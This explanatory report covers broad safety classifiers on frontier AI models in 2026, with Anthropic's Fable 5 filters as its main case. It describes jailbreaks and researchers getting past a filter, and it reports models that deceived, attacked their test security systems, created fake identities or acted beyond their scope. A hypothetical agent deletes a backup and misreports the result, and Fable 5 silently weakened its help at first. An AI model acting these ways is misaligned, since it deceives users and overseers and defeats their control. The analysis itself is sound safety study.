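# Broad Safety Classifiers as a Condition of Releasing Stronger AI Models

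## What a deployment classifier is and how broad ones came into use

A deployment classifier, usually called a filter for short, is a separate AI system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, or both while people are using the model, and can block an answer. It is normally much smaller than the model it guards. Since June 2026, some of the strongest models on public sale have come with filters that cover whole fields, such as offensive cybersecurity or most of biology. These filters block many harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Developers accept this because it lets them release the model sooner and to more people.

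The American company Anthropic uses deployment classifiers on Claude Opus 5, a model it released in the summer of 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request. Anything the probe flags goes to a second model, which Anthropic trained to judge the input and the output. The check covers everything the model reads on the user's behalf, including files, search results and connected tools, so an attached document can trigger it even when the user's question is harmless.

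### Filters, trained refusals and log review

A filter is one of several ways to keep a model from helping with harm. The oldest is to train the model itself to decline harmful requests, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Another is to search records of past use for patterns of abuse. Anthropic uses both alongside its filters because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), no single layer is reliable but several together make misuse very difficult. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describe the same layering for those companies' models. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also lists the more drastic option of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing it from the training data.

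The filter differs from other safeguards in that it runs outside the model, during the conversation. A developer can therefore retrain it in weeks without changing the model. Anthropic did this twice in the two months after it released Claude Fable 5, once for cybersecurity and once for biology. A developer can also switch a filter off for some customers and keep it on for the rest. Trained refusals are harder to vary by customer, but it is possible. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

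Log review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can reveal an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests, which a filter that checks one exchange at a time may well miss. Anthropic therefore requires all traffic on its strongest models, including business customers' traffic, to be kept for 30 days. It also uses the records to find harmless requests that its filters blocked by mistake.

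A figure for "refusals" in a safety report may describe the model, a separate filter or the two combined. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) apply to the model without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production. LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological work, found in September 2026 that nearly all refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation.

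### The vocabulary

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, such as a question about blood test results that triggers a safeguard against biological weapons. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful request that the filter lets through, such as a request for help with a dangerous experiment that a would-be attacker presents as coursework. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that capable adversaries know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

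Much advanced knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A shop owner who wants to repair her website and a thief who wants to exploit it can both ask where it is vulnerable. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that whether a query is harmful depends on who made it and why, and that a safety system usually has neither piece of information. Better analysis of the text alone will not fully solve this problem. Some biology research is hard to classify even when everyone's motives are good. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

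Uplift is help towards causing harm that a person could not have got from other available tools or models. A model that repeats what a library chemistry textbook explains gives no uplift, however alarming the subject. The term matters in arguments over filters because it shifts the test from whether a topic is dangerous to whether an answer adds to what people can already get. The result of that test can change whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

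A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In the simplest form, a user keeps rewording a refused request until the model answers it. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

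Fallback means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For example, if a classifier blocks a student's question to Claude Fable 5 about how cells divide, a notice appears and an older model writes the answer.

### The release of June 9, 2026

The best documented broad filters are those around Claude Fable 5. By April 2026 Anthropic had finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software, through a programme named Project Glasswing, and said it hoped to offer everyone the same level of ability once its safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that the public version came less than three months later.

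On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with filters on, and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic also planned a trusted access programme for a small number of biology researchers, which would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity filters. Each group of vetted users gets the same weights with a particular set of filters removed, so "Mythos" does not mean a model without any filters.

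Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Unlike the others, the distillation filter looked for signs of large-scale copying, whatever the subject. Anthropic justified it indirectly, arguing that a copied model could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. When a filter fired, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered in place of Fable 5, and the user got a notice.

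According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI systems without telling users. Researchers and developers objected loudly, and Anthropic quickly changed the rule so that these requests also led to an open refusal or a visible fallback.

Anthropic said at launch that the filters fired, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. It also said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

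The 5% figure is the share of conversations or work sessions in which a filter fired at least once, and it counts both correct and mistaken blocks. Anthropic published it on the day of release and attributed it to "early data", so it can't describe how the wider public went on to use the model. It is also an average over very different users. If one session in 25 belonged to a biologist, and the filter fired in all of those sessions and no others, the overall rate would be 4%, which is within the published figure, but the model would be nearly useless to biologists for biology.

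### From narrow filters to whole fields

Anthropic had used filters for some time before Fable 5, but they covered much less. In 2025 the company decided that Claude Opus 4 might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction and gave it stricter safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Its filters then blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. OpenAI set out stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the level that its own rules class as high capability, and cited them in an August 2026 post on cyber capabilities as a precedent for its approach to cybersecurity. In November 2025 xAI had an input filter for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported how often it missed. Blocking filters for cybersecurity are more recent, and Anthropic's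 Claude Opus 4.6 had none. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, models could carry out several stages of a cyberattack on their own, so a filter that looked only for exploit code would have missed the other stages. Models had also become better at real scientific tasks in biology, and the company was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, as well as about the direct weapons questions that its old filter caught. It was no longer certain that the narrow filter was enough, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked.

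Other companies now run their own filters, though few are as openly broad. OpenAI puts system-level classifiers around GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that these tasks are open only to a limited group at first. Google surrounds its Gemini models with some filters that customers cannot change and others whose thresholds they can set, according to Google Cloud's *Safety overview*. Gemini 4 Argon, available to developers since October 13, 2026, adds real-time screening, though the source for the screening is a vendor's blog, Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*. On some products that carry Grok 4.6, xAI adds input and topical filters for biological and chemical weapons and safeguards specific to cybersecurity, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model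 Card* (2026).

These arrangements are only loosely comparable. Google's adjustable filters deal with common types of harmful content rather than blocking a field of research. xAI aims its filters at weapons and, in the same model card, promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". OpenAI's approach is closer to Anthropic's. It expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they may interrupt work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

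### What the decisions trade against one another

Anyone who sets up a filter of this kind is trading three quantities: harmful requests missed, harmless requests blocked, and users lost.

Because serious misuse is rare, making a filter catch slightly more of it can mean blocking many more harmless requests. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest misses 5 harmful requests and stops about 20,000 harmless ones. If the developer makes the same filter more cautious, so that it misses only 1 but wrongly blocks 5%, it stops about 50,000 harmless requests. The change prevents four more harmful answers but blocks about 30,000 more harmless requests, annoying or hindering the users who sent them. A better filter can reduce both kinds of error, but building one takes time, and the developer has to use the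 filter it has at release.

Whether the four justify the 30,000 depends on what a single harmful answer could lead to, and the companies differ on this. Anthropic justified its launch setting by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. xAI wrote in September 2026 that it considers refusing too much as serious a risk as aiding malicious use, because blocked researchers and health workers may be slower to detect an outbreak. Each position suits the commercial interests of the company that holds it, but that is no reason to dismiss either.

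The number of harmless requests a filter blocks does not directly determine how many users leave. A programmer whom the system switches to Opus 4.8 once a month may hardly notice. A virologist who meets the filter all day has little reason to pay for Fable 5, and Anthropic conceded in August that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. Some users leave altogether, while others move only the affected work to a competitor, which is harder for the developer to see. By September Anthropic was adjusting its safety interventions as it released Claude Fable 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the package as a response to customers' concerns. Losing users also matters for safety, because a filter has no effect on requests sent to another company's model.

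## Choosing between delay, vetted access and a broad filter

A developer whose model is dangerous in only a few fields can hold the model back until its safeguards improve, give it only to vetted users, or release it to everyone behind a filter that blocks those fields. Anthropic chose vetted access for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a broad filter for Claude Fable 5 in June, so its two releases show what a developer gives up with each choice.

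### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It had also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called unusual.

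Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. The model's listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost.

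This arrangement helped the chosen defenders but denied the model to everyone else, including people such as accountants and novelists who posed no threat to anybody's network. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model before releasing models this capable more widely. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the security risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

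With Fable 5, Anthropic restricted access by the subject of a request rather than by who was making it. The danger remained, since Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Accountants and novelists could now use a model of that class. Security engineers at companies outside Glasswing could too, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered their sensitive security questions instead.

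OpenAI combined all three options for GPT-6 Astra. In early August it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed the release to run more safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After a delay of several weeks, the company released the model that month behind filters and opened advanced security work only to a small group of testers. In practice, a developer often has to decide how long to delay a release while it works on a filter, and which users to exempt.

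### Anthropic's case for releasing early

In an August 2026 post about biology, Anthropic explained why it released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all of biology. It judged that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. It did not yet have a filter precise enough to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and it estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic chose the broad filter so that people in other fields could use the model immediately, although it expected to frustrate legitimate biology users.

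Releasing a model with a crude filter can look better than delaying it until a precise one is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people want the model, 3% of them for biology, and a precise filter would take eight more weeks. Users would lose 8 million user-weeks of access if the release were delayed. If the model were released with a crude filter, the 30,000 biology users would each lose eight weeks of access for biology, or 240,000 user-weeks in total, but could still use the new model for everything else.

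Even the biology users are no worse off than they would have been under a delay. With the filter, they used Opus 4.8 only for biology, whereas under a delay they would have used it for all their work. They can fairly complain that the filter is imprecise, but waiting would not have given them the stronger model for biology any sooner. Early release does add risk, because some harmful requests will get past the filter during those eight weeks. Anthropic made the filter broad to keep that number low.

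Anthropic's estimate of the delay looks about right for everyday biology questions, since it announced a more precise filter on August 7, 59 days after the launch. Professional researchers would have waited longer, because the new filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. The wait might have been longer for everyone, because Anthropic finds mistaken blocks using records of real traffic, which an unreleased model doesn't produce.

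However, a delay also helps people who never use the model. Mythos Preview was restricted to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools. If a filter on a public model fails, defenders lose some of that time. The user-weeks in the example don't include this benefit, which is the best reason to wait when defenders can reduce the danger.

### Whether the dangerous work can be separated

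Anthropic's argument holds only if the developer can separate the dangerous uses of a model from most of the valuable ones. If dangerous requests were scattered through everything people do with the model, a filter broad enough to catch them would block nearly everything, and releasing the model behind that filter would be little better than delaying its release.

Biology is fairly easy to separate from other subjects, so a filter can block the whole field with little effect on people who draft contracts or build spreadsheets. Separating dangerous work from harmless work within biology is much harder. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. This is why Anthropic blocked nearly the whole field at launch.

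Whether the remaining uses are "most of the valuable ones" depends on whether one counts requests or benefits. The filters for all fields together fired in less than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data, so the volume of blocked work was small. But Anthropic also believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good lies in biology and medicine. If so, a biology filter may block a large share of the benefit even though it stops a small share of requests. That is a strong reason to give vetted biologists access quickly, but it does little to justify delaying the whole release, since a delay would keep the model from biologists too.

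Cybersecurity skill is harder to separate from a model's other abilities because it comes from ordinary programming ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security directly to its coding, because a model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its flaws. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers attack skills increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer would therefore struggle to train the skill out of a model without making it worse at programming, and has to rely more on filters.

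Those filters have to work during everyday coding, where fixing a bug and looking for a way to break in can start with the same question. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might also interrupt long tasks run by an agent (a model that carries out a job in many steps by itself). Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted because the filter can make a mistake at every step. If it wrongly fires on one step in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a job of 500 steps has about a 39% chance of being interrupted.

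The case for early release is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity, because a crude biology filter mostly inconveniences people who ask about biology. A crude cybersecurity filter also disrupts the work of programmers who don't think of themselves as doing security work, and narrowing it to spare them would let more attacks through.

### Defenders, attackers and open-weight models

Many security professionals object that filters hinder defenders rather than attackers. Herman Õunapuu, a software engineer, angrily describes one such case in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Õunapuu asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product Õunapuu works on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. Õunapuu turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run),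 which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix. Õunapuu argues that criminals simply use models without safeguards, so the filter hinders only people who follow the rules.

This is one person's experience, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI respond by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders, though Õunapuu objects to the identity check and the wait of several business days.

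The other reply is that the models without safeguards are weaker. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models, whose developers control access. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

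A filter on a closed model protects only while this gap lasts. If the July figures still hold, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026, and one as capable as GPT-6 Astra is due between January and April 2027. These models could arrive later, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. AISI tested only cyber skills, so there is no comparable estimate for biology in its figures.

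Õunapuu is right about work that open-weight models can already do. GLM 5.3 handled the repair, so criminals could get the same help without Claude. But the objection fails for work that only the strongest closed models can do, because attackers have no unfiltered substitute. A filter limited to that work would annoy far fewer defenders, but the developer would have to update it whenever a strong open-weight model came out.

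### Filters that attackers can bypass

AISI's latest test shows how much hacking ability a filter may have to block. On December 1, 2026, the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) lists 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, at a median cost of $429, and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

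AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do, not what the public can get from them with the safeguards on. An attacker who got past the safeguards could use that ability for a few hundred dollars.

This is the basis for a second objection, that a filter attackers can bypass does not justify releasing the model. Both companies have taken this position temporarily. In April Anthropic held that its safeguards were not ready for a public release of Mythos Preview, and in August OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened its own safeguards. Anthropic concedes that universal jailbreaks may be impossible to rule out, so anyone who insists on a filter that nobody can bypass will probably never approve a public release.

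The companies aim instead to make misuse slow and difficult, with other safeguards behind the filter. This is a reasonable standard, but it has to rise with the model's abilities. A filter that takes a skilled attacker several days to bypass may be good enough for a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network. It is much less reassuring for one that breaks into a hardened network every time, because the attacker gains far more for the same effort. Delaying release makes sense as long as further work is making the safeguards much harder to bypass.

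### A lesser product for the public

Some critics object less to the safety reasoning than to what customers receive. In *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), one blogger complained that OpenAI had shipped Astra without the part that earned its rating. The post concludes, "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use". The same complaint could be made about Fable 5, which costs twice as much as Opus 4.8 but gives someone who buys it for security work Opus 4.8's answers to the sensitive questions.

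Anthropic replies that without the broad filter, the public would have had to wait to use any of the model. This is a convincing answer about value for money, as long as the developer discloses what it blocks. Customers who find Fable 5 not worth the price can keep using Opus 4.8.

The case for combining a public filter with vetted access is weaker on fairness, because a private company decides who gets the strongest abilities. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were very large firms, and a small business with the same need to secure its software had to work with weaker abilities. Withholding the model from everyone would have been more equal, but it would have left the large firms' software, which a great many people depend on, less secure.

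### Dangers that come from the model itself

A filter against misuse is designed for a harmful user and an obedient model, but sometimes the model is the problem. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

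Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tidy up the company's files. The agent deletes a backup without permission, then reports that everything went well. The request and the wording of the reply are both harmless, so a filter for weapons or hacking would have nothing to block. Vetting users would not help either, because the office manager did nothing wrong.

OpenAI treats this danger, which it calls misalignment, separately from misuse. For GPT-6 Astra it added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. These monitors are also classifiers, but they check the model's behaviour instead of the user's purpose. OpenAI says they cannot replace good alignment, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was already using them.

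It is also hard to tell whether a model has the problem. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task in 56% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that AISI later found GPT-6 Astra carrying out unsanctioned attacks in other simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use. Still, a perfect score on one conduct test does not guarantee good conduct in a different setting.

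Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. Companies have strong financial reasons to release, and some users responded to the delay by saying they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The same argument applies to releasing a model behind a filter, because the company that profits from an early launch also judges whether its filter is good enough. The US government overruled one such judgement in June, when it suspended Fable 5 days after its launch. The model returned in July with the government involved.

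## Deciding what the filter should block

Before training a classifier, the developer has to write down which requests it should block. It should clearly block a request for ransomware and allow one for help setting up a firewall, but many requests fall between these and are useful to both attackers and defenders. For those, the developer can ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

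### Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the intended boundary of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. It sorts activities into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; hiding an intrusion from security software; sabotaging a power or water system | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a network to test its security); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
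| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing flaws that someone has already identified; working out how a piece of malware operates | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

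Ransomware is in the prohibited category because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. The gap is smaller for some other prohibited activities. For example, security teams regularly practise evading detection tools to test their own. Anthropic still prohibits help with evasion because it could do a lot of harm and real attackers often use it.

High-risk dual-use work is a normal part of security professionals' jobs. A penetration tester takes much the same steps as a criminal, and the main difference is that the network's owner has agreed. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy likewise forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. But anyone can claim to have permission, and a filter cannot verify the claim. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category for the general public, including the many testers who do have permission.

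The filter is hardest for users to predict in the low-risk category. Anthropic is not very worried about these requests and would like to allow them, but it still blocks a large fraction so that fewer high-risk requests get through. A user whose work is listed as "low-risk" may therefore still have requests blocked.

Because the categories describe activities, two questions about the same file can get opposite treatment. Asking how an uploaded piece of malware works is reverse engineering, which Anthropic considers benign, but asking why it keeps crashing is debugging malware, which Anthropic prohibits.

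Anthropic leaves some questionable uses of computers out of the filter, such as scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate filters block some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

### Flaws that other models can find

For most of the list, the activity alone determines the category. Vulnerability finding appears in two categories, depending on whether other models can find the same flaw. If many widely available models can, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too and help fix it, because blocking the request would hinder the defender while attackers could still find the flaw with another model. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, Anthropic wants to block the request, because an attacker who used the model would learn of a flaw that nobody else knew about.

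Suppose the owner of an online shop asks Fable 5 to check the site's code. If the login page has a common mistake that any scanner would catch, the filter should let the model point it out. If the shop relies on a browser flaw so intricate that only a few top experts could spot it, the filter should stop the model from revealing it. In both cases, the filter should block the model from writing a working exploit, because attackers can sometimes build one from just a public report or a software patch.

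Anthropic does not want to block vulnerability finding altogether. It shares the security profession's long-standing view that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

This distinction was at issue when the US government intervened over Fable 5 in June. Amazon researchers had got past the filter and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

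Amazon's researchers had therefore obtained nothing special by the uplift test. Anthropic ran this comparison itself while trying to get the model back on sale, but the claim is specific enough for others to check if they have Amazon's report. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would interrupt more harmless coding. The written boundary would have allowed most of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but in practice the developer also has to satisfy a government that may want more blocked.

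### Why the boundary moves

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes a good example of how uplift changes over time. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software, in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. This would have helped an attacker a great deal. A model that does the same thing today gives an attacker no uplift, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

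The same change can happen within months. If open-weight models stay as close behind as AISI estimated in July, by the end of the year one of them might be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June. Anthropic has already changed what it blocks, and now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code with Claude Fable 5.1, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

A developer can also move the boundary the other way by releasing a stronger model, which may find flaws that no other model can. The developer has to repeat the comparison whenever it or a rival releases a model.

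Anthropic also has to decide how to compare Fable with rival models. It makes more sense to consider what a stranger can get from those models with their filters on than everything they are able to do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is very good at finding flaws, but OpenAI restricts how ordinary users can apply that skill. If Anthropic ignored those restrictions, it might lift a block because it assumed attackers could use Astra instead, even though OpenAI blocks that use. If both companies reasoned this way, each could relax its filter by pointing to the other's model.

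How quickly and cheaply a model finds flaws also matters. If one model takes an hour to find a flaw that another finds only after weeks of expensive searching, the faster model helps attackers even though it finds nothing new. In its threat scenarios, OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* likewise focuses on whether the model could make high-impact cyberattacks cheaper. Anthropic's rule partly accounts for these savings because it refers to flaws that other models cannot "easily" find, but a developer that applied it as a yes-or-no test would miss much of the danger.

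### What a single request reveals

The uplift test is difficult for a classifier to apply. A request to check code for security problems reads the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for 20 years, and nobody knows which it is until the model has searched the code.

The filter can also use the answer's description of the flaw, but that description does not show whether other models would have found the flaw. To find out, someone would have to run those models on the same code, as Anthropic did with the flaws from Amazon's report. That was practical for one disputed case, during a review that took about two weeks, but it would be far too slow and expensive for every request.

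A developer therefore has to use rougher signs, such as how complex the flaw looks or whether the user wants a working exploit. These signs are sometimes wrong, since a flaw that looks complex may be well known and a simple one may have gone unnoticed. This is one reason to expect a filter for vulnerability finding to block more than its written rules require.

More detailed rules would also fail to stop an attack split across many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk across whole operations, which can span several sessions or accounts.

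### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology

Blocking a short list of weapons questions, as Anthropic did before Fable 5, works best against someone with basic training who wants to make a known weapon but doesn't know some of the steps. Anthropic calls a model that could meaningfully help this person CB-1. A CB-2 model could substitute for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

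In June 2026 Anthropic placed the model behind Fable 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but the model's *System Card* (2026) calls this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models. Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. These groups might have trained scientists who need help with one hard step and can present it as ordinary research. A filter that looks for questions about weapons would probably let that request through.

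There is some reason to think such groups exist. In August Anthropic cited a 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active programmes for offensive biological and chemical weapons. These states would not necessarily use a public chatbot, but they could spend a long time trying to get past its filter.

Anthropic's other reason was that its models had become better at practical science. It tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the model could not have looked up the results. Mythos 5 did better than sophisticated AI models built to work with proteins, even though Anthropic had not specifically trained it for this task.

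Better predictions of this kind could improve gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The test is limited evidence of that danger, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting and someone designing a pathogen would have many harder problems to solve. The test does show why a list of weapons questions was no longer enough, since a scientist could ask for the prediction without mentioning weapons.

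Anthropic therefore kept its old weapons filter and added new classifiers that are triggered when the topic is biology or chemistry. A topic is much easier to define than a danger, because people usually agree on whether a question is about biology but may disagree about whether the answer could help someone make a weapon. A developer who wants to release a model soon can write a topic rule quickly and be fairly confident that the filter will apply it correctly.

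The drawback is that a filter covering all of biology also blocks a patient asking about a blood test and a pupil revising for an exam. Anthropic's evidence about viral shells and well-resourced groups supports blocking advanced research, but not questions like these. The patient and the pupil lost access only because the more precise filter was not ready until August.

### Virology, toxicology and molecular design

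The filter continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design after August. These fields are hard to separate into requests to allow and requests to block because the same laboratory work can be used for good or to cause terrible harm.

A team making a live vaccine and a team making a biological weapon both have to grow the pathogen, and both might ask why their culture is growing poorly. If the developer blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses, the vaccine team can't get help either. An exception for users who mention a vaccine would also let the weapons team through, because it would claim to be working on one.

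Captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from research on snake venom, shows the same problem in toxicology. A rule against isolating toxins would have blocked the project near its beginning, when the scientists had a poison and only hoped it would lead to a medicine. At that stage, a filter would have had little evidence of their purpose except their own description of their plans.

A user might ask for help designing a molecule that attaches to a particular protein in the body. The methods can be much the same whether the molecule will heal or harm. Blocking such requests also gives up a large benefit. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and one study yielded strong drug candidates for nine of its 14 protein targets. A drug researcher using the public version of Fable cannot get this help.

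Uplift is also harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic could test whether other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report by running them. Testing a model's advice about a virus usually requires comparing it with laboratory results. These take time to produce, and some experiments would be too dangerous to do just to test a model. A developer therefore has less evidence that an answer adds nothing to what people can already get, and more reason to block it when in doubt.

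### How Google and OpenAI draw the line

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds that help Google decide when a model may pose a higher risk. It covers misuse in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and is meant to identify the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The thresholds apply to the whole model and do not separate one request from another, so they are not much use to a virologist who wants to know whether Gemini will answer a question.

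Google also publishes test results for individual models. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports "low unjustified refusals" and gives changes in safety scores from the previous version. These figures may reassure customers that the model is not refusing far too much, but nobody could tell from them which security or biology requests it should refuse. In this respect Anthropic's list is more useful to an ordinary user, even though the company's filter often blocks more than the list suggests.

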